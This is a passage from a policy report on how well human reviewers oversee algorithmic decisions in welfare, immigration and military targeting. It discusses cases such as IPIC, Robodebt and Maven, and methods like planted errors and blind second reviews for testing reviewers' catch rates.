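| Formal authority | A rejection needs a manager's approval and an acceptance doesn't |
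| Protection from targets | Rejections fall whenever the backlog grows |
| Someone to escalate to | Staff keep correcting the same fault and nobody changes the system |

### A tool that asks for reasons only when staff say no

Small incentives can weaken the authority staff have. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which suggests the next immigration action an official might consider. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the tool using documents the campaign group obtained after a year of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a suggestion, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change their decision if they reject a suggestion than if they accept it.

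Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and must spend three minutes explaining each rejection. Rejecting 20 of them would take an extra hour. An official who is behind and only half sure that a recommendation is wrong therefore has a reason to accept it.

Wrongly accepting a suggestion is more likely to harm a migrant than wrongly rejecting one, yet officials have less time to reverse an acceptance. There are reasonable grounds for the design, since explanations of rejections show the designers which rules produce bad suggestions, and the longer window for reversing a rejection lets officials reconsider when new information arrives.

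The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) sets out the Home Office's defence of IPIC, which applies fixed rules and isn't a trained model. The Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out; staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents, not on how carefully officials review recommendations.

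The extra data-entry step is a safeguard only if the official reconsiders the decision at that point. Having no target is also less reassuring when the screen makes one answer quicker to give.

Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about how much IPIC affects. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends only which case to move forward, not whether to grant an application or bail. Both may be right, because moving a file to the top of a queue doesn't decide the case but can determine who faces enforcement first. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the immigration tools that the government was trying out or using.

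### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The basic fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple enough for a trained benefits officer to recognise, though staff had targets that rewarded speed over checking. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported none.

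Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2023, a royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way had no proper legal basis. It also heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. The scheme continued until 2019 and produced unlawful debts for more than 400,000 people.

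Taylor and the lawyers had the knowledge to disagree, but nobody they could escalate to was willing to stop the scheme, and the targets discouraged their colleagues from looking closely. A better explanation on the screen would have changed very little.

The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised a claimant's score. An official then reviewed the high-scoring claims by hand, but the system gave no reason for the score, so the official began with a suspicion and had no way to test it.

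Officials applied a strict reading of the law, which courts long upheld, so a small paperwork mistake could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

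The algorithm was only part of the problem. Officials also pursued families it had not selected, and the repayment rule would have ruined people even if every score had been accurate. A reviewer with full authority over the scores would still have applied that rule. Reviewers can correct errors in how a policy is applied, but they need lawyers, courts or ministers to change it.

### A welfare tool without error figures

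A Dutch city gives caseworkers a tool called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies the written law as coded rules, which legal experts have checked, and the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from the city's staff, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups to help map how the tool is governed, and then worked out how it could fail.

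In one scenario, Avola uses out-of-date personal data and wrongly finds a claimant ineligible. The caseworker trusts the result because the tool seems only to apply the law. The claimant's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If the city handles each complaint separately, nobody notices a pattern and the contractor never hears of the fault.

This scenario is hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. One participant guessed that caseworkers might avoid disagreeing because they would have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. No caseworkers took part in the study, so it can't show what pressure they feel.

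The documents provide firmer evidence of a weakness. In the city's own assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights, the answer to a question about error measures was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count, the city can't know that errors are marginal or teach caseworkers which ones to expect. The public register of algorithms lists the assessment as done but doesn't give its findings.

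### Authority to override discriminatory advice

Governments often rely on reviewers to catch discrimination as well as factual errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the experiment in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

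The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, among other things, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Some worked without AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

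The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. The AI could therefore shift the pattern of discrimination even though participants often ignored it, and participants used some of their discretion to favour applicants they already preferred. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

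The experiment may understate what reviewers could do in a public agency. Participants earned a few euros depending on how well an applicant they chose had performed, and nothing for being fair. They were choosing between two people instead of checking a decision under a legal duty of equal treatment. But the 13 participants who joined later interviews and workshops suggested that real workplaces have a similar problem. They saw their job as representing their employer's point of view and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override the AI, and said they rarely found out whether a decision had been right.

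Giving reviewers more authority will not reduce discrimination by itself. The agency also has to tell them that fairness is part of their job and compare outcomes across groups, including the outcomes of overrides.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks such results are typical. He examined 41 laws, policies and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, nearly all the evidence contradicts the assumption that people can provide the oversight these policies require.

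A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, and a right to human review after the decision helps only those who know about it and can wait for it. Human discretion can also make decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

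Green's second criticism is that the promise of oversight legitimises tools that no agency should use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

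Agencies can also promote an algorithm's accuracy, then point to the human reviewer to deflect criticism of it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it merely a "second opinion" when the public objected.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, the agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

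- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would need evidence to support any plan for human oversight. It would first test the plan in a laboratory with ordinary people, then with the officials who would do the job, and keep monitoring it after launch. In the proposal's second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's justification. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

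### Replies to Green

Green himself considers it an open question how much oversight could improve. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The later Colorado trial of a risk score for child-protection teams also had promising results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines when oversight is effective, whereas Green starts by presuming that it isn't. The two approaches are compatible, because an agency that knew the conditions for effective oversight could produce the evidence Green wants.

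Some of Green's evidence also depends on what counts as a bad override. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may be prejudiced, or may put more weight on public safety than the algorithm's designers did. Treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score is much harder to defend.

A small council also can't easily run two rounds of experiments on every tool, and volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like a caseworker with 80 open files. Limiting the requirement to high-stakes uses, as Green does, reduces the burden, and several councils could share the tests of a common product. Public approval might become a formality if councillors approve a long report they haven't understood. A majority may also approve a tool that harms an unpopular group; Robodebt had plenty of political support. Bans on certain uses would help only if someone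 had foreseen the harm.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green's position seems stronger when a decision can leave someone in prison or without food. An agency shouldn't cite its reviewers as the reason a tool is safe if it has no evidence that they catch errors.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system and the people who control it.

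Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let the core's cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

This made the accident much worse, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe and chose to keep the reactor running. A presidential commission described these wider failures but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

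Elish argues that the operators were blamed out of proportion to the control they had, not that they made no mistakes. The wrongful arrest in Detroit fits this pattern. Green recounts that the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police investigation. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers had made the error likely.

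Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. Senior people are sometimes held responsible. The Robodebt commission directed most of its criticism at ministers and senior officials, and the Dutch scandal brought down a government. In both cases this took years, and the families and benefit recipients suffered in the meantime.

Gaube and colleagues recommend defining roles and responsibilities clearly, but a definition can make matters worse if it assigns every wrong output to the reviewer. A fairer definition would base responsibility on what the reviewer could have known and changed. Before the launch, the agency could write down who is responsible for the data, the error rate, the staffing and the targets, and let reviewers record when they lack enough time or information. If something goes wrong later, an investigator can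 see who knew about the problem and who could have fixed it.

### Military lawyers and civilian-harm specialists

In a targeting cell, the commander normally has the authority to refuse a strike but relies on others to identify reasons for refusing. Military lawyers say whether a strike would be legal. Civilian-harm specialists study who lives and works near a target, help update the no-strike lists, and investigate past mistakes so that staff can avoid repeating them.

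The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States hasn't ratified it but provides such advisers as a matter of policy. American military law also lets a command's senior lawyer communicate directly with the lawyer of the command above, so they can escalate an objection. That route is useful only if lawyers believe they can object without damaging their careers. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. A commander's legal adviser could reasonably conclude that objecting had become riskier, although the dismissals don't show that any lawyer has since kept quiet about a particular strike.

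A lawyer is also poorly placed to catch a wrong label like the one in the Minab case. That is more the job of a civilian-harm specialist, who can look for a playground in recent images or ask an aid organisation what the building is.

The Pentagon expanded this work after an action plan in August 2022. According to Crootof, it adopted a formal policy, set up new institutions and hired about 166 people, partly because mistaken strikes waste military resources. She writes that under Hegseth the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions. She sees the strike on the school in Minab as a result of these changes.

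The link is plausible because work on the no-strike lists stopped after the cuts, but Crootof's claim is an argument rather than the finding of an investigation. There were also few specialists for the number of possible targets, so even a full team might not have reached this school in time. The programme lasted only a few years, so there is no good comparison between similar campaigns with and without it.

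The cuts shift the advisers' work to intelligence analysts and targeting staff, who may have less training in it and whose superiors may be asking for more targets. Defenders of the cuts could say that commanders remain bound by the law of war and that fewer advisers means faster decisions. Since June 2026 American commanders have also been personally accountable for meeting their obligations on AI. A commander who must answer personally for a mistake, but has lost the people most likely to find it, is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island.

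An armed force could avoid this by treating these posts as part of the targeting system. If it was allowed to use AI to choose targets on the assumption that specialists would check for civilians, cutting those specialists should trigger a new review, just as removing a sensor would.

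## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An agency can train its reviewers well, protect them from targets and still not know whether they catch mistakes. The simplest way to check is with a list of requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of items an auditor might tick under the EU's AI Act, such as whether reviewers have been trained on the system's limits and whether there is a stop button. The agency can instead have reviewers work with the system for a set period and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correct.

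The count is better evidence, because an office could tick every item on the list while its reviewers missed most errors. But it requires people who can run such studies, and results from one office may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist is inconclusive. That saves money on minor decisions. For a strike or an asylum refusal, a checklist alone is always inconclusive, because none of these items measures how many errors reviewers catch.

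### Catches, misses and false overrides

Signal detection theory provides a way to do the counting. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, partly to study how radar operators tell aircraft from noise. Gaube and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI, treating a wrong output as the "signal" that the reviewer has to pick out from the correct ones.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. The reviewers' work can then turn out in four ways:

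| | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation (50) | Catch: 20 | Miss: 30 |
| Right recommendation (950) | False override: 40 | Correct acceptance: 910 |

The reviewers changed 60 recommendations, an override rate of 6 percent, but 40 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. With the 30 errors they missed, 70 final decisions were wrong, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations. A manager who saw only the override rate might think the reviewers were checking carefully.

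The catch rate is 40 percent (20 ÷ 50) and the false override rate is 4.2 percent (40 ÷ 950). False overrides still add more errors than the reviewers catch, because the lower rate applies to 19 times as many cases. With 20 catches, the reviewers would reduce the total number of errors only if they made fewer than 20 false overrides.

The theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones, called sensitivity, and how suspicious they have to be before they override, called the criterion. A manager can change the criterion just by telling staff to be more sceptical. The standard version of the theory, which assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, predicts what would happen to these reviewers:

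| When reviewers override | Catches | False overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On slight suspicion | 30 | About 106 | About 126 |
| As in the example | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Only on strong suspicion | 10 | About 10 | About 50 |

More scepticism leads to many more wrong decisions, while less only brings the total back to that of the software alone. To do clearly better, reviewers need higher sensitivity, which might come from an independent source of evidence or practice on the system's known mistakes. If this let them catch 30 errors with only 10 false overrides, 30 final decisions would be wrong.

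Counting all errors equally can be misleading, though. If the 1,000 recommendations are to strike, the reviewers have prevented 20 wrong strikes and lost 40 real targets, so their work is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than twice as bad as a lost target. The agency should set such a ratio before the test, when nobody knows which ratio would make the result look good.

### Agreeing on what counts as an error

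The example assumes that somebody knows which 50 recommendations are wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to know this. The three-month field study followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

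The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In week nine the researchers let them filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive replies to their comments. The researchers also adjusted the assistant once, based on the comments so far. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing most, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't fix this if reviewers never see their corrections change the system.

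The study looked at the quality of the work and did not measure catch rates. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The most relevant finding for testing is that the tutors contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. One tutor realised they had seen something as a problem in one chat and "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues point out that measuring how well reviewers detect errors requires a fixed standard of what an error is, and that someone in charge has to choose it.

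For asylum summaries, the standard might count leaving out any threat or act of violence as an error, but not leaving out a bus journey. Other questions, such as whether a claimant is credible, often have no agreed answer. The agency could ask several experienced officials to decide a set of old cases separately, and test reviewers only on the cases where the officials agree. This would make the test easier than the real job, because it would leave out the most doubtful cases.

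The popular filter also makes it harder to measure how common errors are. Reviewers who choose their own cases will probably pick the interesting ones, and the errors they find there can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest. Each reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of cases.

### Planted errors

The most direct test is to insert wrong outputs and see which reviewers notice them. Airport X-ray software does this by adding a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to react as if it were real, and a message then explains that the threat was fictitious.

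Suppose an asylum office plants 30 faulty summaries and its caseworkers catch all of them. They could still miss errors in other summaries. With a true miss rate of 9.5 percent, they would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 30 (0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times). So at 95 percent confidence, the office can say only that the miss rate is no more than about 10 percent. If the caseworkers miss three of the 30, the upper limit rises to about 24 percent.

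Showing a lower miss rate requires many more planted errors. The office would need 59 catches out of 59 to show a miss rate below 5 percent, and 299 out of 299 to show one below 1 percent. These rates also describe the group as a whole. If ten caseworkers share 30 planted errors, each gets three, which is far too few to judge any one of them.

The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Designers can plant only the kinds of error they know about, so a perfect score is no evidence that reviewers would catch other kinds. Planting also makes errors more common, and psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers who see a planted error every hour may therefore be more alert than they would be with one real error a week. Staff may also learn to recognise planted errors or warn each other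 about them.

If a test contains only planted errors, a reviewer can catch all 30 by rejecting everything. The office therefore has to score the ordinary cases too, by checking how many of the rejected outputs were correct.

A caseworker who misses a planted fault may refuse a real person asylum, whereas an airport screener who misses a fictitious bomb does no harm because the bag never contained one. Someone who knows which asylum cases contain planted faults must therefore intercept them before a decision takes effect, or the office can use copies of closed files. In targeting, false targets should be used only in exercises, on a system that can't send orders to real weapons.

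### Second reviews, exercises, logs and outcomes

A blind second review tests reviewers on real errors. The agency takes a random sample of finished cases and has another person decide them from the evidence, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer accepted the AI's output, because those cases contain the errors the reviewer missed.

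The second reviewer will make mistakes too. Suppose a second reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time checks the 1,000 decisions above, of which 70 were wrong. If each decision is a yes or no and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 113 cases. The first reviewer will have been right in about 47 of these, so a third person has to settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors. A second review also won't find mistakes in evidence that both reviewers rely on, such as the wrong label on the school in Minab.

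When the Home Office checked its asylum summaries, 45 of 203 failed. These checks tested the software, not the caseworkers. But if caseworkers had already used those 45 summaries, officials could look up what the caseworkers did with them. That would give a small measure of how often reviewers catch errors, without planting any.

Exercises can test what happens under pressure. During a gun battle, the Vincennes crew misread an altitude that they would probably have read correctly in a classroom. A realistic exercise would therefore include the usual queue, interruptions, slow communications and the last hours of a shift, with software that is right most of the time. Even then, people who know that nobody will die may take more risks, or may check more carefully because an assessor is watching. Laboratory experiments are even further from practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*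 (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers are only starting to examine how people oversee AI in real settings.

Logs of the time spent on each decision are easy to collect and cover every case. They are most useful for showing that a proper review was impossible. Nobody can read a 50-page transcript in four minutes, or weigh much evidence in the 20 seconds per target that a Lavender user described. A long time is much weaker evidence of a proper review, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. If managers set targets for time spent, staff will learn to leave the case open on screen without reviewing it.

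Finally, the agency can track outcomes through appeals, complaints and damage assessments after strikes. These concern the harm that oversight is meant to prevent, but the evidence arrives late and is one-sided. A claimant who was wrongly refused may appeal and expose the mistake, while one who was wrongly accepted has no reason to complain. If an officer rejects a strike, nobody may learn whether the lorry carried a launcher. In war, civilian harm may go uncounted unless the force investigates reports of it.

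No single method measures all four results in the first table. Planted errors measure catches, and a blind second review can estimate misses and false overrides if the sample is large enough. Langer and colleagues also propose, in their 2025 seminar report, comparing the system's performance with and without oversight. This comparison would have immediately revealed the problem in the worked example.

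### Finding out why reviewers missed an error

A catch rate of 40 percent doesn't show what to fix. The framework that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026 can help with this. Besides its layers of oversight, it lists three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it, which an investigator can use as questions about each miss:

1. Was the relevant information available to the reviewer in time?
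2. Did the reviewer notice it?
3. Did the reviewer interpret it correctly?
4. Did the reviewer have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
5. Was there a workable way to intervene?

If most of the 30 misses fail on the first question, the reviewers couldn't have seen the problem, so more training won't help. If most fail on the fourth, reviewers may catch many more errors in a test than in real work, where rejecting an output could annoy a manager.

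The framework also describes three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, the person detects errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, called synergy, people and AI do better together than either would alone. The reviewers in the example detect some errors but fall well short of synergy, because the software did better without them.

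Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. This is useful to know before launch, but filling in a template tests the plan for oversight but not the people carrying it out. The paper lists how to evaluate effectiveness as an open question.

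### Who does the testing in defence

In the United States, the armed services have their own testers, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. A Pentagon office above them, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because of concern that the Pentagon lacked a clear, independent view of how its weapons performed, according to CBS News.

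In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he considered much of the work redundant and thought the office was slowing the fielding of weapons. Former senior defence officials replied that the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove a critical independent check.

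The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The testing office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also lost outside help when the Pentagon ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, did for it, according to CBS News.

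The gap is especially wide for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of such programmes. By February 2026, a separate office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

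The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's budget by a further two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet the Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A much smaller office would probably struggle to do this well, particularly if it also had to test the operators. Testers need real operators, realistic workloads and enough cases to measure how often officers miss the software's mistakes, because a trial of how often software recognises a launcher doesn't measure this.

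Congress wanted an independent office because a service that wants a weapon quickly has an incentive to set an easy test. That concern remains, although defenders of the cuts can argue with some force that the services will still test their own weapons and that long reviews keep useful equipment from troops. People who would replace live review with design-time controls should be at least as worried, because their approach depends on finding faults before a system goes into use.

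Software also changes after its first test. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test repeatedly as the product develops, and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report.

Outsiders now have less access to test results. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation after DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The watchdog group POGO (2026) has archived copies of the annual reports. The later text of the U.S. House of Representatives' defence bill has a section on making those reports available.

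### Recording failures and near misses

The Senate committee's draft would also set up a repository of incidents covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Near misses are particularly valuable because they are usually more common than disasters and the people involved can still explain what happened. The chatbot report that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship was a near miss. A good record of it would include who decided to check the underlying intelligence, what made them suspicious and why nobody had checked earlier.

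Each entry should therefore preserve the AI's output, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the time available and what the reviewer did. It should also include the software version, so that investigators can find similar cases.

A repository of reported errors can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because unnoticed errors go unreported. A rise in reports may mean that the system is getting worse or that staff are more willing to report errors. Their willingness depends heavily on what happens to them when they do. For this reason, American aviation lets pilots and controllers report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Operators would probably report few errors to a military repository if commanders could use it to punish them.

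### Results that should stop deployment

There is no generally accepted catch rate below which an agency must stop, so the agency has to set its own limits and should write them down before the test. Someone other than the manager who gets credit for launching the system should apply them.

The first limit applies to the final decisions. The agency should not deploy the software if, after weighting each kind of error, it finds that people do worse with the software than without it. If people using the software do better than people alone but worse than the software alone, as may be true in the worked example, the review is adding errors. The agency then has to redesign the review or admit that it serves a purpose other than accuracy, such as having a person who can give reasons. The agency shouldn't remove the reviewer from a decision that the law or basic morality reserves for a person.

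Serious errors need a separate limit, because a good average can hide them. If an agency will tolerate at most one serious undetected error per 1,000 recommendations, and the software makes such errors in 5 percent of cases, reviewers can miss no more than 2 percent of them (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). To show this with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would have to catch all of 149 planted errors. If they caught all of only 30, the true rate could still be almost five undetected errors per 1,000 recommendations, so the agency should not go ahead on that result. If engineers reduced the software's error rate to 1 percent, reviewers could miss up to 10 percent of the errors, and catching all 30 would be just enough to show that they met this limit, provided that they stayed as alert when errors became rarer.

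Once the system is in use, one serious error can justify suspending it for that type of decision if the investigation finds that the reviewer could not have noticed the error. Other reviewers would miss it for the same reason, so there is no point in waiting for a larger sample. A ship under missile attack may be an exception, because switching off its defences could be more dangerous than the fault. Its commander would need a fallback that the crew had already practised.

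An agency should also stop if it can't do the test because it has no agreed standard of error, no records or no one qualified to run it. It might accept that uncertainty for a minor decision, but not for one that could kill someone or return them to torture.

The tests also have to be repeated, even after a pass. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often, but mention software updates and changes of personnel as possible triggers. If a force had measured how often its officers caught the mistakes of Maven's old language model, it would have to measure again with the replacement.

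## Keeping review meaningful as the number of decisions grows

A catch rate holds only for the workload testers measured it under. An officer who spots four out of five wrong targets when 30 arrive in a shift may spot far fewer when 300 arrive. New software can multiply the number of recommendations within months, and most agencies can't hire and train reviewers nearly as fast. An agency therefore has to work out how many decisions its staff can review properly, and what it will do with the rest.

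### How many reviewers the work needs

The calculation uses the number of decisions per hour, the minutes a proper review takes, and the share of working time that reviewers spend reviewing instead of attending briefings, handing over to the next shift or taking breaks:

reviewers needed = (decisions per hour × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × share of working time spent reviewing)

The US Army's goal is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If each decision needs a ten-minute check and reviewers spend 80 percent of their time checking, the Army would need 1,000 × 10 ÷ (60 × 0.8), or about 208 reviewers. Twenty reviewers spending the same share of their time checking would have about 58 seconds for each decision.

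The 208 people all have to be on duty at once. Covering a whole day in eight-hour shifts would take about 625 people, before allowing for days off. Staffing for the average also leaves no spare capacity for peaks. If 1,200 cases arrive in one hour, 208 reviewers will leave 200 waiting at the end of it, and they will never clear this queue if the flow then returns to 1,000 an hour. With 11 more people, they would clear it about three hours later.

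On the other hand, 208 is too many if most of the decisions are easy. Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the goal covers both "choosing and dismissing targets". Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions are dismissals that take 20 seconds each, and the other 100 take ten minutes each. About 27 people could then do the work, which isn't far above the Army's 20. This works only if officers can recognise a hopeless candidate in 20 seconds. With that staffing, no more than 100 targets an hour can go forward, however many the software proposes.

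Managers should set the time for each review by testing how long people need to catch errors. If they instead divide the existing staff's available hours by the number of decisions, they will always get a time the staff can meet, but it may be too short to catch any errors.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The comparison behind the Army's goal comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which the XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers practise finding, identifying, ranking and firing at targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds. In the first exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of a base in North Carolina, and the soldiers passed the target to a Marine missile unit. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the transfer took 743 minutes. By 2024 the corps could make the transfer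 in less than a minute.

Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, interviewed people who had worked on the exercises and watched one in June 2023. She reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

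This is a large gain in output, but the two groups weren't doing quite the same job. The staff in 2003 were choosing real targets in a country full of civilians, while the soldiers in the exercises were firing at practice targets. Probasco writes about how the Army developed the software and deliberately leaves out operational details, so her comparison doesn't show whether the 20 people caught as many mistakes as the 2,000 did.

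The corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became. If he had also judged them by how many planted errors the soldiers caught, each 90-day development cycle would have produced that figure.

The exercises do include one good example of oversight. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The soldiers knew the software well and had its engineers nearby. Both conditions become harder to meet as the number of users grows.

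### Maven's growth and the war with Iran

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. It had about 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

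Most of these users are probably not reviewers. Some use Maven for logistics, and others produce detections that somebody else has to check. A growing user base can therefore increase reviewers' workload as easily as reduce it.

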